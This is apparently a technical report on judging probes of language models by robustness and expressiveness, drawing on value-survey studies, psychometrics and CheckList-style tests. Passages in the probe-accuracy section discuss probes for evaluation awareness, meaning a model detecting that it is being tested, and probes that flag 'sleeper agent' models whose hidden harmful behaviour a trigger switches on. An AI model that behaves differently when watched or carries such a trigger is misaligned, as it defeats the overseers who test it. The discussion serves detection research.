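# Robustness and expressiveness as criteria for evaluating probes of language models

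## What a probe reads and why accuracy is not enough

A probe is a procedure for reading some property of a language model, such as how important it rates family or whether it takes a statement to be true. Some probes ask the model questions and read its answers, while others read the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Robustness and expressiveness are two criteria for deciding whether to trust a probe's readings. A probe is robust if its reading stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as labelling the answer options 0 to 3 instead of A to D. It is expressive if its reading changes when something relevant changes and if it predicts related behaviour. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sets out both criteria for probes that measure values. They also make sense for probes of other properties, where researchers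 mostly test them under other names.

### From text to activations to probabilities

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) use the opening "So long and thanks for all" as an example. The model assigns a probability to "aardvark", "abaft" and every other token, and the program then chooses one, such as "the", and appends it to the text.

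Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. As the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains, a transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original 2017 transformer). The vectors then pass through 12 to 96 or more layers, each of which updates the vector at each position using the vectors at earlier positions. For example, in a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" initially contains little more than the information that the word is a pronoun. After some layers, it may also contain information about both "chicken" and "road", since the sentence could continue with "was too tired" or "was too wide".

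The revision is an addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, give a formula that comes to this:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector at some position after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other positions, and the MLP term (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers call the vectors h activations, or hidden states. There is one for every token at every layer, so a 20-token question produces 640 of them in a 32-layer model.

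The model multiplies the activation vector at the final position after the last layer by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities: p_i = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j).

### Two kinds of probe

A questionnaire probe uses the probabilities at the end of this process. For example, one question in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, is how important family is in your life. The researcher gives the model this question with four options, from A ("very important") to D ("not at all important"), and looks up the logits of the four letters where the answer should begin. If the logits are 4, 2, 1 and 0, softmax over these four gives 83% for A, 11% for B, 4% for C and 2% for D. Shen and colleagues call such a distribution over the options a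 value representation. They also obtain it in two other ways, from the model's probability for the complete answer ("A. Very important") and from counts over repeated samples of free text.

The rescaling hides how likely the model was to answer with one of the four letters at all. The four percentages always add up to 100, even when the model gave the letters a low combined probability and was more likely to begin a full sentence or decline to answer, as models trained to follow instructions sometimes do.

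An activation probe goes in earlier. The researcher collects sentences with labels, runs each one through the model, stores an activation vector for it and fits a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) the vector comes from the last token of each sentence and the classifier is linear:

s = w·h + b

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Real activations are much longer than the three-number example here. With h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.5, the score s is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.0. The logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−s)) converts this score to a 73% probability that the label is 1 ("grammatical"). Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to maximize the probability of the known labels, with a penalty on large weights. Probing for a different target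 requires only different labels, and *BACH-V* (2026) uses activation probes for values.

Questionnaire probes read a model's outputs, so the claim that a model "holds" family to be important is an inference from the 83%. A general preference for the letter A could produce the same figure. Activation probes read the internal state, but they require access that the makers of most commercial models do not give. Shen and colleagues point out that closed models such as ChatGPT do not even provide full token probabilities, so a questionnaire can use only their free text.

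The logit for "A", like the output of an activation probe, is a weighted sum of the entries of an activation vector (leaving aside a normalisation step). Its weights are the row for "A" in the model's own unembedding matrix, and the sum determines how likely the model is to output "A". A researcher fits the weights of an activation probe, however, and nothing guarantees that the model computes a similar sum. Belinkov (2021) counts this as a main limitation of probing in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. Because researchers train the probe separately from the model, a successful probe shows that activations correlate with the property, but not whether the model uses it.

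### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Classifiers are usually judged by their accuracy on examples held back from training. This works for a question like "Which animal lives in the water?", which has a right answer among dog, cat, bird and fish. Value questions such as "How important is family in your life?" have no right answer, so Shen and colleagues set aside the accuracy measures that knowledge tests use. Human survey data do not solve this problem. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey holds the answers of more than 129,000 people, and a researcher can compute how close the distribution a probe reads from a model is to that of, say, German respondents. But the probe's output could be close to the German answers and still misrepresent the model.

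Activation probes are tested on labelled examples, so their accuracy is easy to compute, but it is hard to interpret. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on the comparison, because a probe can pick up a good deal of information even from the activations of a network with randomised weights. Even a score near 100 is weak evidence that a probe has learned the target, because held-out examples normally come from the same collection as the training examples. If a cue accompanies the target throughout that collection, a probe that has learned only the cue will still score well.

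*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that an accurate probe for evaluation awareness can be responding to the format of the prompt. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and several groups have claimed to find it with linear probes that separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions also look different, with rigid templates and lettered options. Devbunova trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the standard way, using questions from three benchmarks and the opening messages of real chats, 1,076 of each and matched in length. At layer 24, the probe labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions "evaluation" and none of the chat messages. Another model then rewrote chat messages in benchmark format, without any hint of a test, and the probe labelled 94.5% of these "evaluation" too. It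 gave that label to none of a set of test items written in a conversational style. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, which indicates that the probe was responding to the template rather than to formal language.

To fix this, Devbunova trained a probe on all four kinds of prompt at once, so that format no longer correlated with the label. False alarms on the rewritten chats fell from 94.5% to 7.2%, and the probe recognised all of the conversational test items. This is less encouraging than it looks, because the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts. The new probe may have learned to tell the sources apart, in which case it would still be relying on a correlate of the label, as the old one did with format. The experiment also covers only one model.

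The wording of the prompts used to build a probe can make it unreliable before it is tested on anything. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied evaluation-awareness probes that take w as the mean activation on prompts that announce a test minus the mean activation on prompts that suggest everyday use. Noël kept the task text identical and varied only the announcements around it. Across four models of increasing size, the correlation between probe score and model size was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Four models are few for a correlation, but the slopes largely held up when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the test items. Surface form alone also separates much of the usual test set, so a direction containing no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

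For some uses of a probe, a good score can be enough. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. It separated triggered from harmless prompts with a score above 99%, on a scale where guessing gets 50%. Such a probe can serve as an alarm without anyone knowing what it responds to, as long as the prompts in use resemble those in the test. Once they differ, whether the alarm still works depends on what the probe responds to, which the score doesn't measure.

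### Where the pair of criteria comes from

Shen and colleagues published their comparison of value probes in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. Earlier work had shown that models favour certain letters and positions in multiple-choice questions, so an obvious test was whether a value reading survives a change of format. Shen and colleagues also explain why this test is not enough. They imagine a scoring scheme that gives every option the same probability whatever the question. It would be perfectly robust, since its reading never changes, but worthless. They therefore also require expressiveness, which they test in two ways. First, they add a country to the prompt and check whether the reading moves towards that country's survey answers. Second, they check whether the reading correlates with the model's ratings of concrete actions, such as taking in a spouse's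 elderly parents or finding them a care home nearby.

Neither test requires a correct answer to the value question, so the criteria can be used where accuracy cannot. They also apply where accuracy can be measured but is misleading. Rewriting a chat message as a multiple-choice item should not change a probe's reading of evaluation awareness, but it flipped the reading of Devbunova's first probe. The probe should also have detected a test written as a conversation, but its reading did not change. It was neither robust nor expressive, even though its accuracy was close to 100%.

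### An older meaning of "expressive"

In the literature on activation probes, "expressiveness" has a different meaning from the one Shen and colleagues use. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) has a section headed "Expressivity", where the term means the range of functions a probe can learn. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, while a probe with several layers of its own can learn far more complicated rules. Belinkov uses the word this way, and Barez and colleagues still did in 2026.

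A more expressive probe is often worse, because it may compute a property itself instead of reading it from the activations. Neuroscientists raise a similar concern about "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could use retinal activity to identify the objects a person is looking at, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects. The same doubt applies to a powerful probe on an early layer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested probes on randomly assigned labels and concluded that the probes in common use had needlessly high capacity. However, Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the failure of a linear probe does not show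 that a structure is absent.

This report calls the older notion probe capacity and uses expressiveness to mean both responsiveness to relevant changes and prediction of related behaviour. Probes with the same capacity can differ greatly in expressiveness. Devbunova's probes were all linear and so had the same capacity, yet the share of conversational test items they recognised went from none to all when the training data changed.

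## The two criteria defined

Both criteria compare a probe's readings on pairs of inputs. Let r(x) be the reading for input x, for example the probability of "very important" when x is the question about family. A nuisance pair consists of x and a version x′ that differs only in ways that should not matter, such as the labels of the answer options. The average distance d between the two readings is the probe's instability:

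instability = average of d(r(x), r(x′)) over all nuisance pairs

A probe with lower instability is more robust. If a reading is a single number, d can be the absolute difference, |r(x) − r(x′)|. For distributions over several options, Shen and colleagues measure how often the most probable option changes (the mismatch rate) and how far apart the distributions are (the Jensen-Shannon distance).

A meaningful pair consists of x and a version x* that adds something relevant, such as a country. Before looking at any readings, the researcher states whether the reading should rise (s = 1) or fall (s = −1). The average change in the stated direction is the probe's movement:

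movement = average of s × (r(x*) − r(x)) over all meaningful pairs

An expressive probe has a large positive movement. However, this formula also gives credit for overshooting. Suppose 70% of people in some country call family very important, and naming the country raises the reading from 0.42 to 0.98. The movement is 0.56, although the reading is as far from 0.70 as it was before. When there is a known target q, it is better to measure how much closer the reading gets:

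movement towards q = average of d(r(x), q) − d(r(x*), q)

In this example the result is 0.28 − 0.28 = 0. Shen and colleagues use this version, with each country's survey answers as q. Their d is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work is the amount of probability moved times the number of options it moves across.

The other half of expressiveness, how well a probe predicts related behaviour, is measured as a correlation over many cases. Shen and colleagues correlate the probability a model gives to one end of a value scale with its rating of an action that fits that end.

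### A probe that never moves

A probe that ignores its input and always gives the same reading has zero instability, but it also has zero movement. Shen and colleagues imagine a similar scoring scheme, which gives every option the same probability. The probe's correlation with behaviour is undefined, because computing it means dividing by the spread of the readings, which is zero.

When Shen and colleagues read values from free text, they split the vote of any answer without a valid option equally among all the options. A model that declined every value question would therefore get 25% for each of the four options under every wording and look perfectly robust.

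A comparison with human answers might not expose the problem. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of survey respondents choose the four options. Shen and colleagues use an alignment score that ranges from 0 for completely dissimilar distributions to 1 for identical ones. The constant probe would score 0.83. The improvement in alignment after naming a country is more informative, because it is always zero for a constant probe.

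### Why the direction of change matters

Not every large response counts as expressiveness, either. In an invented example, three probes each measure the probability of "very important" under three wordings of the question, first without context and then with a sentence about a culture in which family matters a great deal. The added sentence should raise the measured probability.

| Probe | Without context | With context | Instability | Mean unsigned change | Mean signed change |
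|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Useful | 0.40, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.70, 0.66, 0.74 | 0.027 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The instability here is the average difference between pairs of wordings without context. By unsigned change, the erratic probe scores as the most expressive of the three, at 0.33 against 0.28 for the useful one, even though its readings jump around whether or not anything relevant changes. By signed change, its rise of 0.50 under the first wording cancels its fall of 0.50 under the second, and only the useful probe has a net change other than zero.

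A signed change can still mislead if the researcher tries only one wording. Under the first wording, the erratic probe rises by 0.50 and the useful one by only 0.30. Shen and colleagues therefore average over three prompt styles and three arrangements of the options. When the readings in the table are averaged, the useful probe still rises, from 0.42 to 0.70, but the erratic probe stays at 0.50 and looks just like the constant one. Averages alone hide the difference between the erratic and constant probes, so it makes sense to report the instability as well.

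The two numbers also depend on the scale of the readings. Halving every reading's distance from 0.50 lowers the useful probe's instability from 0.027 to 0.013, but it also halves the probe's movement, to 0.14. The probe is no better or worse than before, so the lower instability is not a gain in robustness. Comparing the instability of two probes therefore means little without also comparing their movements.

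### Reliability and validity in psychological testing

Psychologists have long had similar concerns about tests of people. In classical test theory, a score is the sum of a true value and an error. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences, as *We need to talk about reliability* explains:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

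Validity concerns whether the test measures the intended attribute. Expressiveness can be compared to validity, while robustness is closer to what psychologists call agreement than to reliability. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* defines agreement as the degree to which scores are identical, and reliability as the ability of an instrument to distinguish between individuals. The constant probe has perfect agreement, but its reliability is undefined (zero divided by zero) because its readings have no variance, either between individuals or from measurement error.

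Real tests can also have small errors and low reliability. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, had students do seven well-known laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one task, the flanker task, students indicate the direction of an arrow while ignoring the symbols around it. In the first group of students, reaction times when the surrounding arrows pointed the same way had a typical error of 24 milliseconds and a reliability of 0.74. The extra time students needed when those arrows pointed the other way had a smaller error, 15 milliseconds, but a reliability of only 0.40. Almost everyone slows down by a similar amount, so even a small error substantially changes how students rank.

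For a value probe, we can compare questions instead of people. Suppose a probe's readings differ by only 0.03 between wordings of the same question, and by the same amount between a question about family and one about politics. The probe is robust by the formula above, but we can't use it to tell which of the two topics the model rates as more important.

Expressiveness is closer to validity, specifically construct validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed this idea for attributes such as anxiety, which cannot be checked against any single outcome. The researcher derives predictions from a theory of the attribute and checks them. A test of anxiety should correlate with how much students sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If it also correlated with social class or career plans, it might be measuring academic ambition instead.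 The evidence includes both relations that should appear and relations that should not, much like movement and instability.

According to Cronbach and Meehl, whether a stable score supports an interpretation depends on the theory of the attribute. Their example, taken from the psychologist Gulliksen, is coaching. If coaching makes pupils think better in school, their scores on an intelligence test should rise, but if it only makes them better at taking tests, a rise counts against the test. The rise could be equally large in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the coaching did.

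A probe's readings can also match a prediction too closely. Cronbach and Meehl expect only a rough match between test scores and group membership, and they would distrust an intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren. Similarly, if a value probe's readings matched national survey figures almost perfectly whenever the prompt named a country, the probe might be measuring what the model knows about that country. Its readings would still respond to relevant context, but they would be poor evidence about the model's own values.

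### How noise limits a correlation

Noise in a probe affects the two halves of expressiveness differently. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average movement, so with enough wordings the average settles near the right value. A correlation with behaviour is different, because noise pulls it towards zero. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of probe × reliability of behaviour measure)

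Suppose the true correlation between a value and a set of choices is 0.6, the probe's reliability is 0.5, and the reliability of the choice measure is 0.8. The observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √0.40 = 0.38. Even if the value completely determined the choices, the observed correlation would be only 0.63. Asking more questions does not remove this limit, but averaging each question over several wordings raises it. With three wordings whose errors are independent, the error variance falls to a third and the probe's reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The expected observed correlation is then 0.46.

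The effect is large in real data. In the flanker task, Hedge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 between the extra time and the extra errors that conflicting arrows cause. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities raised it to 0.50. They warn that the corrected figure is an estimate, and that the correction always increases a correlation when the reliabilities are below 1. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* tested attenuation more directly by discarding some of the data from pairs of tasks to lower their reliability. Over 1,000 repetitions, low reliability tended to produce correlations below the true ones.

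Attenuation may explain part of the weak link between values and actions that Shen and colleagues report. They read each model's values from the probabilities of the option letters, then estimated and removed its preference for particular option labels. This raised the correlation with action ratings from 0.33 to 0.38 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.35 to 0.40 for Qwen2.5-72B. If reduced noise were the only cause, the reliability of the Llama readings would have risen by about a third. This is possible but hard to confirm, because Shen and colleagues do not report reliabilities. A label preference is also a systematic error, whereas Spearman's formula assumes random errors that are unrelated between the two measures. If the same bias affected both the value answers and the action ratings, it could inflate their correlation.

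Noise seems unlikely to account for the whole gap. To reduce a perfect correlation to 0.40, both measures would need a reliability of about 0.40, or one would need to be even less reliable. These two models changed their top answer less often than any others in the debiasing test. Stable answers do not guarantee high reliability, as the flanker task shows, but a weak relationship between the values and the ratings is at least as plausible an explanation as noise.

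### Earlier tests of the same kind

Researchers tested classifiers with nuisance pairs and meaningful pairs before the work on value probes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language-processing systems. In an invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. In a directional expectation test, the change should affect the output in a known way. Neither test needs labelled data, since both only compare outputs with each other.

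One of the systems Ribeiro and colleagues tested was a commercial Google classifier that rates how positive a text is. Replacing one place name with another in tweets to airlines changed its classification in 20.8% of cases. Appending negative phrases such as "You are lame." made its rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

A classifier that gave every tweet the same rating would pass both of these tests, because the directional test only rules out ratings that move in the wrong direction. CheckList's third type of test, which uses simple sentences with known labels, would catch it. Value questions have no known labels, so a directional test for a value probe has to require that the probe's output move in the right direction.

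Another pair of CheckList tests uses the same edit as both a nuisance change and a meaningful one. The task is deciding whether two questions from Quora ask the same thing. If the tester replaces a person's name in both questions, the answer should stay the same. If the tester replaces it in only one, the questions are no longer duplicates. BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained for this task, did much better on the first kind of test than on the second. They failed 11.8% and 9.4% of the tests with the name replaced in both questions, and 35.1% and 30.1% of those with it replaced in one. Both were about 91% accurate on the standard test.

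In image recognition, an attempt to make classifiers robust made this second kind of failure worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied classifiers of handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Researchers usually make such a classifier robust by training it to give the same answer when an image changes by less than a certain amount. But a small change can turn one digit into another. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, and overly robust classifiers still labelled it a 3.

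One classifier was mathematically proven to give the original label to at least 87% of test images after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Tramèr and colleagues automatically altered 100 images within this limit and asked people what they saw. The classifier gave the original label to 96% of the altered images, consistent with the proof, but its labels matched people's answers on only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, they matched on 12%. Among classifiers trained to withstand changes of different sizes, those trained for the largest changes did worst on such images.

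### Whether probes face the same trade-off

The conflict arises because the training treats all changes of the same size alike. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple can change the image by exactly as much as adding faint random noise to the whole picture. A classifier that ignores all changes of that size will miss the pineapple, and one that responds to them may also respond to the noise. If every change below the size limit preserves the label, however, a classifier can avoid both errors.

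Tests of probes usually rely on lists of specific changes instead of a size limit. Relabelling the options is on the nuisance list, and naming a country is on the meaningful list. As long as no change is on both lists, a probe can have low instability and high movement, as the useful probe in the table does. The two criteria can still conflict through a chain of small steps. "How important is family in your life?" is close to "How much does your family matter to you?", which is close to "How much does your family's opinion matter to you?" The last question is about deference. If ten steps, all counted as nuisance changes, connect two questions whose readings should differ by 0.28, the average step must change the reading by at least 0.028.

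The available results do not suggest a general trade-off either. Shen and colleagues found that readings that respond strongly to a country do not necessarily respond strongly to the arrangement of the options, or vice versa. Removing label preferences made the readings of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B more stable and improved their correlation with action ratings. Devbunova's evaluation-awareness probe became both more robust and more expressive when the training data included reformatted prompts, although the test prompts came from the same sources. The effect was similar but weaker for the digit classifiers. When Tramèr and colleagues added slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data, robust classifiers agreed with people more often, but still less often than a classifier with no robustness training.

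The trade-off is unavoidable when the same change could reasonably go on both lists. Translating a question about family from English into Arabic changes the wording, but it may also be a cue about the asker's culture. No probe can both ignore the translation and respond to it, so the researcher has to decide which it should do. Tramèr and colleagues prove that researchers cannot, in general, replace such decisions with a simple measure of distance. A measure that always put images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits would already solve digit recognition, since one could label any new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

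## Whether value questionnaires give stable answers

Shen and colleagues tested robustness with 206 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, after dropping questions that depend on other questions or on the respondent's own circumstances. The largest groups concern trust and membership of organisations (45 questions) and political participation (36). They put the questions to ten instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following requests. Four were Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and three were Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion. The other three were a Bloomz, a Falcon and a Mistral model, each with about 7 billion. For comparison, they also tested three text-completion models, which lack the extra training.

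Each model received each question in nine forms, combining three prompt styles with three arrangements of the options. The default style consists of an instruction, the question, the options and the word "Answer:". The second style adds the beginning of a reply, "Certainly! I would select option", so that a label should come next. The third puts a solved example about which animal lives in the water before the value question. The options appear in the usual arrangement, with the labels reversed so that "Very important" goes with D instead of A, or with different labels, such as 0 to 3. Shen and colleagues left out typos and scrambled words because they wanted well-formed questions like those in real use.

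### Three ways to read an answer

The token-logit method applies softmax to the logits of the option labels, as in the earlier example about family. It requires looking up the right tokens, because "A" and "A" with a space before it are different tokens. Bloomz puts more probability on the version with the space. Shen and colleagues found that switching versions could change the top answer to more than half of the questions, so they counted both tokens.

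The sequence-perplexity method scores the complete answer, such as "A. Very important". The perplexity of an answer with n tokens is the inverse of the geometric mean of their probabilities, each computed with the preceding tokens in place:

ppl = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(−1/n)

A likely answer has a low perplexity. The reading for option i is its inverse perplexity, divided by the sum over all options:

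p_i = (1/ppl_i) / Σ_j (1/ppl_j)

If every answer were a single token, 1/ppl would equal that token's probability, and the result would be the same as with token logits.

The text method samples ten answers from the model and estimates the probability of each option as the share of answers that choose it, p_i = n_i/10. It samples at temperature 1.0, so tokens are drawn with the probabilities the model computes. Ten samples give a coarse estimate. An option with a probability of 10% will be missing from about 35% of such batches. If a model is split 60 to 40 between two options, two batches from the same prompt will have different top answers about 39% of the time, if ties are broken at random. So some of the text method's instability comes from sampling noise, not from the prompt.

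Researchers sometimes mix these methods within one study. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses token probabilities for models that provide them and ten samples at temperature 1 for the others. If two models were measured with different methods, part of the difference between their results could come from the methods.

### Two measures of change

The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose top answer changes between prompts. It would be 75% if a model chose at random among four options. It does not count changes in the probabilities that leave the top answer the same. In an example from Shen and colleagues, one prompt gives two options probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, so the top answer is the same although the distributions are quite different.

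The Jensen-Shannon distance captures such changes. It compares two distributions p and q with their average m:

JSD = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i/m_i)

This sum is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its square root is the distance. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. In the example, it is 0.30. By contrast, a change from 0.51/0.49 to 0.49/0.51 has a distance of 0.02 but counts as a full mismatch. Shen and colleagues use "distance" and "divergence" for the same results, so their figures are safer for comparing methods within their study than for comparing with other studies.

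### What changed with the prompt

For the token-logit method, the appendix lists how much the readings differed between prompt styles, averaged over pairs of styles:

| Model | Mismatch rate | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.362 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.445 | 0.338 |
| Bloomz-7B | 0.631 | 0.408 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.574 | 0.310 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.289 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.322 | 0.293 |
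| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.599 | 0.473 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.330 | 0.292 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.217 | 0.194 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.136 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B, text completion | 0.659 | 0.358 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, text completion | 0.461 | 0.192 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text completion | 0.413 | 0.152 |

Even the most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B, changed its top answer to about 28 of the 206 questions when the prompt style changed. Llama-3.1-8B changed about 123, which is not far from what guessing would produce.

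Shen and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. In this table, though, the improvement comes almost entirely at 70 billion parameters and above, where there are only two models. Among the smaller models, the 8-billion Llama did worse than the 3-billion one, and Qwen2.5 hardly improved between 3 and 14 billion.

They also report that most text-completion models change their top answer more often than their instruction-tuned versions do but have smaller Jensen-Shannon distances. They attribute this to the models giving the options similar probabilities, so that a small shift can change the top answer. With token logits, only Qwen2.5-7B shows this pattern. The text-completion version of Mistral is less stable than the instruction-tuned version by both measures, and that of Llama-3.1-8B is more stable by both.

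Shen and colleagues measured the effect of the options separately by averaging the readings over the three prompt styles and comparing the three arrangements of the options. The readings still changed considerably, again less in larger models. Sequence perplexity was the most stable method, and in the Llama and Qwen families text was more stable than token logits. Models that were sensitive to prompt style were usually sensitive to the options too. Across models, the correlation between the two mismatch rates was 0.90 for token logits, 0.65 for sequence perplexity and 0.93 for text. For Jensen-Shannon distances, the correlations were 0.53, 0.89 and 0.89, in the same order. The 0.53 correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.065), so a token-logit reading that changes little between prompt styles may still change a lot when the options do.

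### Is sequence perplexity really the most robust?

Shen and colleagues call sequence perplexity the most robust method overall. When they varied the prompt style, its Jensen-Shannon distances were the lowest for every model, but its mismatch rates were lower only for Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. A method that pulls every distribution towards equal probabilities would probably produce a similar pattern, because it would shrink the distances while leaving the top answers as changeable as before.

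The following calculation, which is not from Shen and colleagues, shows that the formula does have this effect. Suppose there are two options, each with an answer of five tokens. After the label, the model only has to copy the rest of the answer from the list above, so the last four tokens each have a probability close to 1. The inverse perplexity is therefore close to the fifth root of the label's probability. If the label probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the fifth roots are 0.956 and 0.725, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.57 and 0.43.

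| | Token logits | Sequence perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.57 / 0.43 |
| Second prompt | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.52 / 0.48 |
| Shift in the first option | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The same model reacts to the prompt in the same way in both columns, but sequence perplexity makes the reaction look about a quarter as large. The top option does not change, since taking a root preserves the order. So sequence perplexity may be stable partly for the same reason as the constant probe. If so, its readings should also respond less to relevant changes. Consistent with this, naming a country improved the token-logit readings more than those of the other methods in most models.

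Flattening alone cannot lower a mismatch rate, so it does not explain the results for Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral, but differences in answer length might. Suppose a four-token answer has a label probability of 0.55, a seven-token answer has 0.45, and all the other tokens are nearly certain. The longer answer then wins by 0.51 to 0.49, because its label counts for only a seventh of the average. This advantage is the same under every prompt style and set of labels, so in a model that is nearly undecided between the labels, it could keep the top answer unchanged for reasons unrelated to values. A more favourable explanation is that weaker models may not copy the list reliably, in which case the words of the answer carry information that the label lacks.

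One could easily test for flattening by multiplying the token probabilities without taking the root. In the example, this restores 0.80/0.20 and 0.60/0.40. If sequence scores remained more stable than token logits after this change, the case for using them would be much stronger.

### Option order and wording in other studies

Selection bias is a model's preference for certain answer labels or positions. Researchers first studied it on questions with right answers. Zheng and colleagues, for example, found that LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8% of the time on a balanced set of 1,000 questions (cited in *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026).

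Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, changed each of 62 World Values Survey questions in ten ways and asked nine models every version 25 times, reading the answers from text. All nine models favoured the last option. They chose an answer such as "Very important" more often when it moved from first place to last, with increases ranging from 5% to more than twentyfold. The increase was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, which was also among the least stable models in the test by Shen and colleagues. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found the same preference for later options in models that simulate demographic groups. Flipping the response scale moved those models' average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

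Rupprecht and colleagues also counted how often a model's 25 answers to a question had an identical distribution before and after a change to the prompt. When the options were reversed, the distributions matched on 69% of questions for Gemini-1.5-Pro, 50% for Llama-3.3-70B and none for Llama-3.2-1B. They conclude that larger models are generally more robust, although the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 68%. The measure favours models that give the same answer every time. A model split 60 to 40 between two answers would produce identical counts in two batches of 25 only about one time in nine, even if the prompt stayed the same. Rewording the question and reversing the options together reduced robustness the most for every model but one. Most models were also less stable on ten-point scales than on four-point scales.

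Some models rarely gave valid answers to certain questions. Qwen2.5-7B gave no valid answer on the scale in 91.3% of cases when the topic was elections, even with the original wording. If such a model's replies contain no valid option, splitting their votes equally among the options, as Shen and colleagues do, would make the model look robust.

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) applied the same prompt changes to value questions and factual questions, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that yield the most common answer at temperature 0. It averaged 0.787 for questions about values and opinions and 0.849 for factual questions. The two groups scored almost the same when words were replaced with near synonyms (0.933 and 0.938). The gap was wider for new labels (0.771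 and 0.827) and wider still for changes of layout such as spacing and separators (0.743 and 0.873).

Scores were by far the lowest for option order, at 0.328 for value questions and 0.485 for factual ones, but these are hard to interpret. Random choices among four options would average 0.53 over four orderings, so 0.328 suggests that the answers changed systematically with the order. This would happen if the models kept choosing the same position, or if they kept choosing the same answer but the analysis compared letters. Kamal and colleagues explain how they mapped substituted labels back to their original meanings, but for shuffled options they mention only tracking the correct answer, which value questions don't have. Until it is clear how they compared answers to shuffled value questions, their results for labels and layout are better evidence.

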